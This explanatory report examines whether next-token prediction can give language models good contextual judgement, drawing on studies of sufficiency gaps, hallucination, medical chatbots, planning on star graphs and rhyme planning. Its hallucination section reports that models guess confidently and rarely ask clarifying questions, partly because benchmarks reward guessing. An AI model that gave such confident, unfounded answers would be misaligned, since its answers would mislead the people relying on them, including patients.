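# Next-Token Prediction and Contextual Judgement in Large Language Models

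## What does a language model predict, and what is contextual judgement?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and to reason. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied the same kind of prediction in people around 1950. He had them guess a hidden passage letter by letter to measure how much information English carries. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, describes the first stage of a model's training as much the same guessing game, with a correction after every wrong guess.

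People disagree about whether learning to predict text can teach good judgement. Critics argue that a system trained this way will do badly when the decisive facts are unstated, unusual or outside the text. Others reply that predicting text well requires modelling the situations it describes. "Next-token prediction" has at least four meanings, which follow from how language models work, but both sides use the term as if it had only one.

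### One sentence, token by token

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words. Words in other languages break into more tokens. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically between 30,000 and 100,000 according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026).

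Take the sentence "The road is wet", count each word as one token, and suppose a model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | 1/4 | 2 |
| The | road | 1/8 | 3 |
| The road | is | 1/2 | 1 |
| The road is | wet | 1/4 | 2 |

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole sentence is the product of the probabilities at each step: 1/4 × 1/8 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/256. This identity holds for any distribution over sequences. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call it the most tempting defence of the method, since a sufficiently good next-token predictor could reproduce any body of text, including text by writers who planned every line in advance. The chain rule does not establish whether training will ever produce such a predictor.

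The last column of the table shows the cross-entropy loss, which training reduces. At each step, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. (Base 2 gives bits; textbooks often use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit.) The total loss for the sentence is 8 bits, an average of 2 per token. If an adjustment to the network raises the probability of "wet" from 1/4 to 1/2, the loss at that step drops from 2 bits to 1. Training repeats such adjustments, always giving the model the correct preceding tokens instead of its own guesses, a practice called teacher forcing.

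The loss depends on what the writer wrote, so whether the road was actually wet affects the loss only to the extent that it influenced the writer's words.

Some of the loss is unavoidable. Suppose that in real text "The road is" continues with "closed" three times in eight, "wet" and "long" twice each, and "clear" once. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities predicts as well as possible from those three words, but its average loss is still about 1.9 bits. Someone who could see the road would predict better. More preceding text can also reduce the uncertainty. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that the average loss of four models kept falling as the preceding text grew longer, with no sign of levelling off.

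To generate text rather than score it, a system has to pick a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, here "closed". Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "wet" a quarter of the time. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 0.5 in effect squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises "closed" from 3/8 to 1/2 and lowers "clear" from 1/8 to 1/18. After picking a token, the system appends it to the text and runs the model again, in a loop called autoregressive generation. A dull or repetitive answer may therefore reflect the picking rule more than anything the model learned. Lin (2026) makes this point in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, against the idea that models can only produce the average of the internet.

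### How a transformer gets from text to probabilities

In most current models, probabilities like those in the table come from a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as the standard architecture for large language models.

A language model's input is the context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The software splits this text into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers set during training. The vectors also carry information about position, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words. They then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two main parts. For each token, attention computes how much weight to give each earlier token and mixes in their information accordingly. A feedforward layer then processes each token's vector separately (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). After the last block, the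 vector at the final position yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Attention matters because the useful clue is often much earlier in the text. Kong and colleagues give the example of people who go to a nearby bar, meet friends they haven't seen for ages, and order something the model has to predict. It is probably a beer or a cocktail, but from the last few words alone, a three-course menu would be as good a guess. They also describe this example in a second way, which is important for the whole dispute. Each document can be thought of as having a hidden setting, here "friends in a bar", that is never written down but changes the odds of every later word. A good predictor can estimate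 that setting from the words it has.

### What later training, reasoning and tools add

The first stage, pretraining, consists entirely of next-token prediction. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion adjustable numbers, on more than 15 trillion tokens. A model fresh from pretraining can reproduce many facts but is not good at following instructions. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early example in which somebody asked a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model produced, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is useless as an answer but plausible as a prediction, since one such request might well follow another in a list.

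Post-training deals with this in several stages. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. It still uses the next-token loss, but only on the response tokens. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses to the same request, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives the model problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and similar fields. The model writes its own attempt rather than matching the next token of an existing text, a checker grades the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

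Models trained this way write out a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a fact or partial result it has written down can affect everything after it. A longer chain also means more computation on the question. Models trained to do this with reinforcement learning are called reasoning models.

With tools, the loop can also include text the model didn't write. The model writes a command such as a web search, a program runs it, and the result is added as text to the context window. Lin cites a comparison on FreshQA, a test of up-to-date factual knowledge, in which retrieved documents raised the accuracy of the older model GPT-4 by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent without any retraining.

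Jurafsky and Martin still consider a system like this a next-token predictor, even when it acts as an agent, because the available actions are simply more things the model can generate. Lin agrees about the mechanism but thinks the description misleads when people take it for a full account of what a system can do. Both views are partly right. The network still outputs a probability for each token at every step. But after reinforcement learning, those probabilities are no longer estimates of how some document would continue, and a description that mentions only prediction leaves out the training that shaped them.

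### Four things the phrase can mean

"Next-token predictor" can refer to a training objective, a network architecture, a procedure for producing text, or a finished product. People often switch between these meanings; Bachmann and Nagarajan complain that writers use "next-token prediction" and "autoregressive architecture" interchangeably.

The objective is the cross-entropy loss on the next token, and the architecture is the network that training adjusts. Either can be changed without changing the other. BERT, an earlier transformer, was trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides, so a transformer need not have a next-token objective. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained Mamba, a network with a quite different design, on the same next-token objective as a transformer.

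The procedure is autoregressive generation, in which the model produces one token after another. Post-training, including reinforcement learning, does not change this procedure. The deployed system is the model together with everything a company adds to it, such as standing instructions, sampling settings, filters, tools and stored memory.

The distinction matters in practice because the two failures have different remedies. Bachmann and Nagarajan observe that if a model has learned to predict well but makes mistakes while writing, a program that checks its output and backtracks could correct the answer. If training never produced an accurate predictor, such a program won't help. An experiment on a chatbot tests the objective, architecture, procedure and product together, so a failure doesn't by itself show that any one of them is at fault.

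### Text, situation and judgement

The word "context" is also ambiguous. In "context window" it means text, but in ordinary speech it means the circumstances, such as who is asking, what they want and what is in the room. The philosopher Christoph Durt separates the two in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding and Large Language Models*, using the linguists' term "co-text" for the surrounding words and "context" for the wider world in which words get their meaning. In this report, "situation" refers to that wider context: the facts, goals and circumstances a request is about, whether or not they appear in the text.

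Durt argues that a language model has only co-text, and that cameras and motors would just supply more of it. The second claim is hard to accept as it stands, since a human eye also delivers only signals. This objection doesn't affect the more useful part of the paper, which recasts the question as how far computation on co-text can make up for missing context. Durt concludes that it can go remarkably far, because people's writing contains the patterns of their dealings with the world.

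Contextual judgement means choosing the answer or action that fits the situation, including its unstated facts. An everyday example, now a popular test for chatbots, comes from *The Model Says Walk* (2026). A person needs to have their car cleaned at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They must drive because the car has to be there, even though the short distance suggests walking. This requirement is a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that rules out an otherwise attractive answer.

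Sometimes the right response to a request is a question. A sensible person who is asked to pass "the box" in a room with two boxes says "Which one?" Jurafsky and Martin use this exchange to illustrate how speakers establish common ground, and they cite research finding that language models tend to guess instead of asking.

Intuitive judgement is quick judgement made by recognising a pattern, without working through explicit steps. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the street may brake before consciously thinking that a child might follow. Long practice can make such reactions very good, and psychologists have tried to identify the conditions under which it does. The nearest counterpart in a model is an answer produced without a chain of thought, though the similarity may be superficial.

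The two kinds of judgement do not always occur together. Someone can judge the situation correctly without intuition, by slowly working out that the car must come along. Quickly recognising a good pattern can also lead to the wrong answer, as when someone hears "100 metres" and says "walk".

### The claims in dispute

The complaint that prediction leads to poor judgement combines five claims. Each concerns a different cause, and any one could be true even if the others were false.

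One claim is that text omits the decisive facts. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) bases its theory on a model of communication in which speaker and listener share a context. That context includes everything except the current utterance, such as who the speakers are and what they said earlier. Someone who later has only the words may lack the context that made them clear. The claim is about the data, so the problem would affect any learner limited to text, whatever its objective.

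The claim about lookahead does concern the objective. Some tasks require working out a later step before writing an earlier one. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing can keep a model from learning to do this because it reveals too much of the answer along the way.

A third claim is that models are biased towards likely wording, so they do worse when the correct answer is an improbable string of words, even on mechanical tasks where probability should be irrelevant. The main source is *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), which divides the problem a model has to solve into the training task, the distribution of the training text and the architecture. Even a clear bias therefore doesn't show how much comes from prediction itself and how much from the training text.

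The car wash question illustrates the claim that salient cues override unstated facts, which *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls "salience bias". The stated distance, 50 metres in that paper's version, draws the model towards answering "walk" and overrides the unstated need to bring the car. The wrong answer alone doesn't show that next-token prediction caused the failure, since post-training or the mix of training text could also produce it.

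Finally, errors may build up over long tasks. If a model has a small chance of going wrong at each token, and one wrong token spoils the result, the chance of a flawless answer shrinks exponentially with its length. This is an objection to generating text one token at a time, and it assumes that the model does not correct its mistakes.

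## How much of a situation can a model infer from text alone?

Seeing the road makes it easier to finish the sentence "The road is". *The Need for an External Observer* (Corielli, 2026) presents a theory of when the text alone is enough. The theory distinguishes three probability distributions that are easy to confuse.

The full process gives the probability of the next token given both the text so far and the circumstances, such as the weather, what the writer knows and what the writer wants. If it has rained all morning, "wet" is very likely. The text-only average gives the probability of the next token given the text alone. It averages the full process's probabilities over every possible set of circumstances, weighted by how likely each set is given the text, so rainy mornings, roadworks and desert highways all contribute. The trained model is the distribution a real network learns from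 a finite amount of text.

Next-token training pushes a model towards the text-only average. More data and larger networks can reduce the model's remaining error in matching that average, but not the distance between the average and the full process, because that distance comes from facts missing from the text.

Corielli considers text sufficient when I(next token; circumstances | text) ≈ 0, where I is the average number of bits by which learning the omitted circumstances would reduce uncertainty about the next token, given the text. This number is close to zero after "The capital of France is" but large after "My sister's flight lands at". The car wash question arguably meets the condition, since anyone can work out from the words that the person has to bring the car.

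### A coin that looks like a pattern

Corielli illustrates the problem with a source that writes only 0s and 1s. The source may be an alternator, which switches symbol every time, or a fair coin. In Corielli's version, the source can change from one to the other partway through, but keeping it fixed simplifies the arithmetic without changing the main result.

Suppose a source is initially equally likely to be an alternator or a fair coin, and it produces 0, 1, 0. An alternator always produces those two alternations, while a coin produces them with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source is an alternator is now 1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.8. The ideal predictor therefore gives the next alternation a probability of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9.

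If the source is actually the coin, the true uncertainty about the next symbol is 1 bit, but a prediction of 0.9 against 0.1 has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The difference of 0.53 bits is the sufficiency gap. Corielli calls the effect "false authority" because the prediction is far more confident than the situation warrants, even though the predictor has made no mistake.

In the example, the overconfidence comes from the missing information rather than from next-token prediction itself, because any learner that saw only the symbols would have the same problem.

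Adjusting the temperature doesn't help either. Raising it to 2 lowers the 0.9 to 0.75, which is closer to the correct probability if the source is the coin, but if the source is the alternator, it raises the chance of writing an impossible symbol from 10 to 25 per cent.

### What narrows the gap

Outside evidence helps. Suppose a signal indicates which kind of source is at work, and in this case it indicates the coin. If the signal is right 70 per cent of the time, the alternator's weight is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the coin's is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the alternator is still more likely. If the signal is right 90 per cent of the time, the weights are 0.08 and 0.18, so the coin is more likely.

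| Reliability of the signal | Probability of "alternator" | Probability of another alternation | Remaining gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The signal makes the right explanation more likely than the wrong one only if its reliability exceeds 0.8, the probability of the wrong explanation based on the text alone. A weaker signal can still close much of the gap between the two. The threshold matters most when a system has to choose one answer.

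In a real system, the signal could be a retrieved document, a tool's output or a user's reply to a question. Corielli adds that the model must have learned to treat such material as evidence. Retrieval also fails when it returns a passage on the right topic that lacks the deciding fact. Programming is a favourable case because existing code, tests and error messages put much of the situation into text, and running the program provides an outside check.

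More text from the same source can also help. A coin has an even chance of repeating the previous symbol at each step, and one repeat rules out a fixed alternator. The chance that a coin keeps alternating for ten more symbols is 1 in 1,024, but if it does, the predictor becomes almost certain, wrongly, that the source is an alternator.

Increasing scale does not help here, since the predictor is already ideal. Real models are not ideal, though, and real prompts contain far more clues than three symbols, so a larger model may pick up clues that a smaller one misses. The theorem shows that some gap can remain after all such improvement. It does not estimate how large the gap is in ordinary requests, so a chatbot's bad answer could come from a sufficiency gap or from plain error.

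### Is the ideal predictor making a mistake?

In 800 runs of the example, 400 with each kind of source, all 400 alternators and about 100 of the coins would begin with two alternations. The next symbol would alternate in all 400 of those alternator runs and about 50 of those coin runs, which makes 450 of the 500, or 90 per cent. The prediction of 0.9 is therefore exactly right on average, but too high when the source is a coin and too low when it is an alternator.

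A person who had seen only 0, 1, 0 should also say 0.9. But people can often get more information, such as by walking over and looking at the coin. Comparing human and machine judgement is therefore unfair if the human can see the room and the machine has only one typed sentence.

Corielli argues that a model can't measure the sufficiency gap from its own text-only predictions, and so needs an external observer. This is true of the gap in a particular case, because the model can't tell from those predictions which source is at work. But an ideal predictor's probabilities do show that something is unsettled. A coin with a 90 per cent bias towards alternating and the mixture of alternator and fair coin both give the next alternation a probability of 0.9, but the biased coin gives two further alternations 0.81, while the mixture gives 0.85. From such differences one can calculate that identifying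 the source would remove 0.27 bits of uncertainty on average, so it would be worth asking which source it is.

### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller went further in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), arguing that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning at all. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

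"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and replies in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, and when the remaining islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, a vague compliment is enough. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with only some sticks. The octopus has no useful reply because it can't connect "bear" or "sticks" to anything.

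One response to Bender and Koller's octopus argument is that the octopus had too little to read. The two islanders may never have discussed bears in their messages, whereas a language model's training text includes safety leaflets, hunting stories and arguments about whether to play dead. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2, a small model by later standards, the islander's plea for help with a bear, and its continuations were unhelpful. Current chatbots give sensible advice. This is evidence against the argument as a prediction of what such systems could do. It isn't a clean test, though, because many current models have also trained on images and human feedback.

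Others dispute the account of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, which text can reveal. The idea has roots in linguistics. Schüle explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2024) that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, and that a transformer represents "play" differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, draws on the view that a word's reference depends partly on its history of use in a community. On that view, a model's "bear" might refer to bears even though the model has never encountered one, much as people today can refer to Aristotle without having met him.

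For contextual judgement, the more important distinction is between general knowledge and particular facts. The message already mentions the bear and the sticks. The octopus lacks background knowledge about them, which a large enough library can supply. Whether a network trained on that library forms an internal model of bears is a question for experiments on networks. But an octopus that had read everything ever written about bears still wouldn't know how far away this one is, or whether the islander can reach a boat. These are Corielli's omitted circumstances, and the octopus can learn them only by asking.

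### Why models guess instead of asking

In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, without giving any context. The chatbots gave three different wrong answers, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and none asked where the user had come across the letters (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026).

Choosing a good question can also be difficult. Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang tested this in *QuestBench* (2025), using problems that each lacked one necessary fact. The models had to pick from a list the question that would supply it. Leading models did well on school arithmetic but chose correctly only 40 to 50 per cent of the time in logic and planning. Some could solve the complete version of a problem but not identify what was missing from the incomplete one.

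*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation for the tendency to guess. Even if the pretraining text contained no errors, it would state many people's birthdays, and a model that matches the statistics of the text would produce birthdays at about the same rate, including for people whose dates it never saw. For those people, the model has no basis for choosing one date over another, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but the training loss would penalise it for predicting the text very badly.

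The proof compares writing with a sorting task in which half the items are valid statements and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting by accepting statements whose probability is above a certain threshold. If the model is calibrated and there are many more possible errors than valid statements, the rate at which it produces errors must be at least roughly twice its rate of mistakes in the sorting task. Spelling follows patterns that make the sorting easy, but birthdays follow no such patterns.

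For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound depends on the share that appear exactly once in the training text. If that share is 20 per cent, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once to estimate how much had not been seen at all.

Kalai and colleagues state that the proof applies to any system that fits the distribution of its training text, whether or not it predicts one word after another. The result therefore traces a failure to the pretraining goal of matching text, which next-token prediction is one way to pursue.

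In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) prove within a related framework that more training data alone cannot eliminate false statements once a model produces statements absent from its training text. Their proof assumes that all such unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays but much less so for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rule can be right about sums it has never seen.

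A model can also abstain, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the 2025 paper, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Post-training could teach abstention, but developers choose between models using tests that discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives partial credit. Where abstaining earns no credit, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while admitting uncertainty or asking a clarifying question scores nothing.

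In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how much this matters, using 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Each of four reasoning models answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right before → after | Wrong before → after |
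|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

This simple check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but each of these models would rank lower on an accuracy-based leaderboard if it used the check.

The proposed remedy is to state the scoring in the question. For example, if a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, answering is worthwhile only above 75 per cent confidence. All four models abstained more as the stated stakes rose, but not enough. When the penalty for an error was three or nine points, each model without the consistency check scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. These were frontier reasoning models, so training to reason had not removed the overconfidence.

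Most of this evidence concerns facts that a model never learned. The 2025 paper deliberately leaves out cases where the answer depends on the user's situation, such as a question about "phones" from someone who means landlines. The theorems about pretraining don't extend to those cases, but the argument about grading does, because a test that marks "Which kind of phone?" as a failure also rewards guessing.

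### Patients who leave things out

In medicine, the person asking often doesn't know which facts matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants imagined being the patient, named the conditions they thought relevant, and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Some worked with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

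When the models were given the full written scenario without a human user, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. Participants who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone identified the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time, while participants using them did so less than 44.2 per cent of the time, about the same as the control group.

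The transcripts suggest that the conversations lost information in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of the chats, well below their score with the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with a message that left out information needed to identify the condition, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to say.

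Users often didn't adopt the models' good suggestions. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 per cent of these were correct. The participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 38.7 per cent. Even when a model has the relevant facts, it still has to convey them in a form the patient can use.

Some of a model's errors come from inconsistency rather than missing information. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages that contained nearly the same facts. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

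The comparison with the models' solo performance also can't separate the effects of two changes. In the chats, the models had fewer facts than in the full scenario, and they had to respond to whatever the user asked rather than to a direct instruction to name conditions. No clinician answered the same messages, so the study can't show how much better a person would have done with the same text. It doesn't isolate the effect of next-token prediction either, since all three models had been through post-training.

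Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the real users, and their results did not predict which scenarios real users found difficult. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would have missed much of the difficulty real users had.

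The study took place between August and October 2024, and newer reasoning models might do better. Higher scores on complete case descriptions wouldn't show that they do, because the models in the study were already good at naming conditions from such descriptions. Doctors interview patients partly because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and a medical chatbot would need to interview them too.

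## Does training on the next token stop a model from learning to look ahead?

A problem can state every relevant fact and still be hard to answer one word at a time, because the best first word may depend on how the answer ends. Similarly, a crime writer usually chooses the culprit before planting the first clue. Critics of next-token prediction doubt that it can teach a model to decide on the ending first.

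By the chain rule, a perfect next-token predictor would plant clues as well as crime writers do. But training adjusts the network in many small steps, and those steps may never reach such a predictor even if the network could represent it.

### A puzzle with one hard step

Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrate the problem they see in teacher forcing with a puzzle called a path-star graph, in which several separate arms lead out from a central point. The model receives a shuffled list of connections, a start and a goal, and has to write the path from one to the other. A small example with two arms might have these connections:

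31→17, 12→56, 22→9, 8→31, 9→63, 12→8, 17→44, 56→22

The start is 12 and the goal is 44, so the correct answer is 12, 8, 31, 17, 44. Working backwards is easy. Only one connection ends at 44, and it comes from 17. Only one ends at 17, and it comes from 31, which is reached from 8. Working forwards is harder because the first move is a choice between 8 and 56, and nothing near the start shows which is right.

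Teacher forcing turns the puzzle into four separate predictions:

| Correct tokens already shown | Token to predict | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | Trace the path back from 44 |
| 12, 8 | 31 | Find the connection that starts at 8 |
| 12, 8, 31 | 17 | Find the connection that starts at 31 |
| 12, 8, 31, 17 | 44 | Find the connection that starts at 17 |

The last three predictions need only a simple lookup, which networks learn quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the lookup, its loss on those three tokens is close to zero, so they have almost no further effect on training. But 17 and 31 could have helped the model learn the backwards solution, because they are its intermediate steps.

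The 8 is then the only number left that can train the model to plan. To predict it by working backwards, the network has to do three lookups in a row internally. The loss improves only if all three are right, because even one wrong lookup makes the result arbitrary. If the network had ten possible operations at each stage, it would have to find the one combination in 1,000 that works, and every further stage would multiply the number of combinations by ten.

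### Same graphs, different training

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on path-star graphs: GPT-Mini, a small transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer; and Mamba, which has a different architecture. For each shape of graph, they used 200,000 training examples and tested the networks on new graphs of the same shape.

They also changed the training in two ways. In "teacherless" training, they replaced the revealed answer tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so the model had to predict the entire path from the graph alone. In reversed training, they kept teacher forcing but had the model write the path from the goal back to the start. The table gives the percentage of new graphs solved. Each arm has four points beyond the centre, except in the row marked "long", where each has 19.

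| Network and graph | Standard training | Answers hidden | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Mini, 2 arms | 49.8 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| GPT-Mini, 5 arms | 19.1 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-2 Large, 2 arms | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 Large, 5 arms | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| GPT-2 Large, 10 arms | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| GPT-2 Large, 2 long arms | 49.2 | 0 | 99.9 |
| Mamba, 2 arms | 48.5 | 0 | 98.5 |
| Mamba, 5 arms | 20.2 | 0 | 99.1 |

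With standard training, every network did about as well as picking an arm at random. Hiding the answers raised GPT-2 Large's accuracy from 19 to 99 per cent on the same five-arm graphs. It didn't help Mamba, and it failed on graphs with long arms. Bachmann and Nagarajan report that in most of these failures, the task had become too hard for the network to learn even the training examples.

They also checked that the networks were using the lookup. Given a randomly chosen first step, the trained networks followed that arm to its end at least 95 per cent of the time on every graph in the table, whether or not it led to the goal. Given the correct first step, GPT-Mini rarely made a mistake even on paths 40 points long, so small errors building up along the way don't explain the failure.

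This is unusually direct evidence that a failure comes from training on the next token, because changing the training fixed it. But the reversed version also uses next-token prediction and teacher forcing, and it worked on every graph in the table. The failure arises when the hard decision comes before the steps that would justify it. People often write this way, for example when they give a recommendation before their reasons.

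No one knows how often the problem affects ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a story in which Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to be a double agent. They speculate that a model with the betrayal already in its input may find the explanation easy to predict, and so never learn that the author had to plan it first. They have not tested this, and they did not try very large models. They found that hiding the answers helped a small transformer learn three-digit addition from fewer examples, which suggests that the effect is not limited to graphs.

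### How far can a model plan without writing?

Newer experiments show that the failure is only partial. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) studied latent planning, which is looking several steps ahead without writing the steps out. They also used star graphs, but asked the model for only the first step of the path, so there were no later tokens it could get by lookup.

Xu and colleagues measured depth by the number of points on each arm, so the example above has depth four. They ignored depth two, where the right first step is the point next to the goal. They trained each model on one depth at a time and counted that depth as solved if the model did clearly better than guessing for at least one number of arms. Under their threshold, a model that guessed would pass a given test only about once in 100,000 tries.

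| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer's result is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's earlier one. The shortest arms they tested had four points, just beyond the depth that this transformer could learn.

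Increasing scale helped much more with the number of arms than with their length. Qwen 2.5-7B easily handled ten arms at depth three, where the small transformer failed completely, but it got no deeper. Going from 1.6 million parameters to GPT-4o added only two steps. GPT-5.4 (March 2026) reached depth five without examples and depth seven with them. Its real limit may be higher, since OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for that model.

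The difficulty disappeared when Xu and colleagues trained models to trace the path back from the goal in a chain of thought before answering. The models then solved problems of depth 20, the deepest in the study, after only 20 training updates. The written path helps in the same way as the reversed answers in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiment, by putting the easy steps before the hard decision.

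Xu and colleagues distinguish between discovering a strategy and executing it. Models they fine-tuned on problems of depth six, seven or eight never did better than chance. But models that had learned the task on problems no deeper than five did better than chance at depths up to eight. So models could execute the strategy at depths where they could not discover it from training examples.

Models discover how to search a graph much more easily when they train on a mixture of depths. According to Xu and colleagues, Saparov and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on a mixture of easy and hard graph searches and reached near-perfect accuracy at a depth of at least 15. Each extra level of depth only requires repeating the same backward step once more, so a model that can solve depth three is close to solving depth four. A model that sees only depth eight gets no training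 signal from a partly correct search.

Execution also has limits. On problems deeper than those it had trained on, 95 per cent of the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B's wrong answers were points on the correct arm. In those cases, the model had found the right arm but had not followed it back to the first step.

This ceiling is hard to blame on next-token prediction itself. The models trained on a next-token loss, but only on a single answer token, and any method that scored only that answer and allowed no written steps would give them equally little to learn from. The ceiling also doesn't easily explain poor contextual judgement. The car wash question needs perhaps two steps: washing the car requires having it there, and walking would leave it at home. A limit of five or seven steps is more likely to matter in a task like planning a long schedule, where an early choice can rule out a much later one.

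### Planning a rhyme

Ordinary text mixes easy and hard cases, and models trained on it do sometimes plan ahead. The best-known evidence comes from rhyming couplets. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added a second line ending in "rabbit". They examined the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, and found that some represented "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

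When they suppressed those activations, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the words leading up to the rhyme also changed. "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" became "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme, by adding activations for that word.

This was persuasive but covered only a few examples from one closed model. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed a simpler test in *What's the plan?* and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over many lines ending in one sound, such as "-ing", then did the same for another sound, such as "-ight". Adding the difference between the two averages to its activations at one token near the end of the first line should push the model from one rhyme to the other.

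The change worked in all the models, and in most of them the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed. One model had followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To check that the middle of the second line was preparing for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the final word and the first line, which contained the word to rhyme with, then asked the model to supply the final word again. It chose a word with the planned sound more often than expected by chance.

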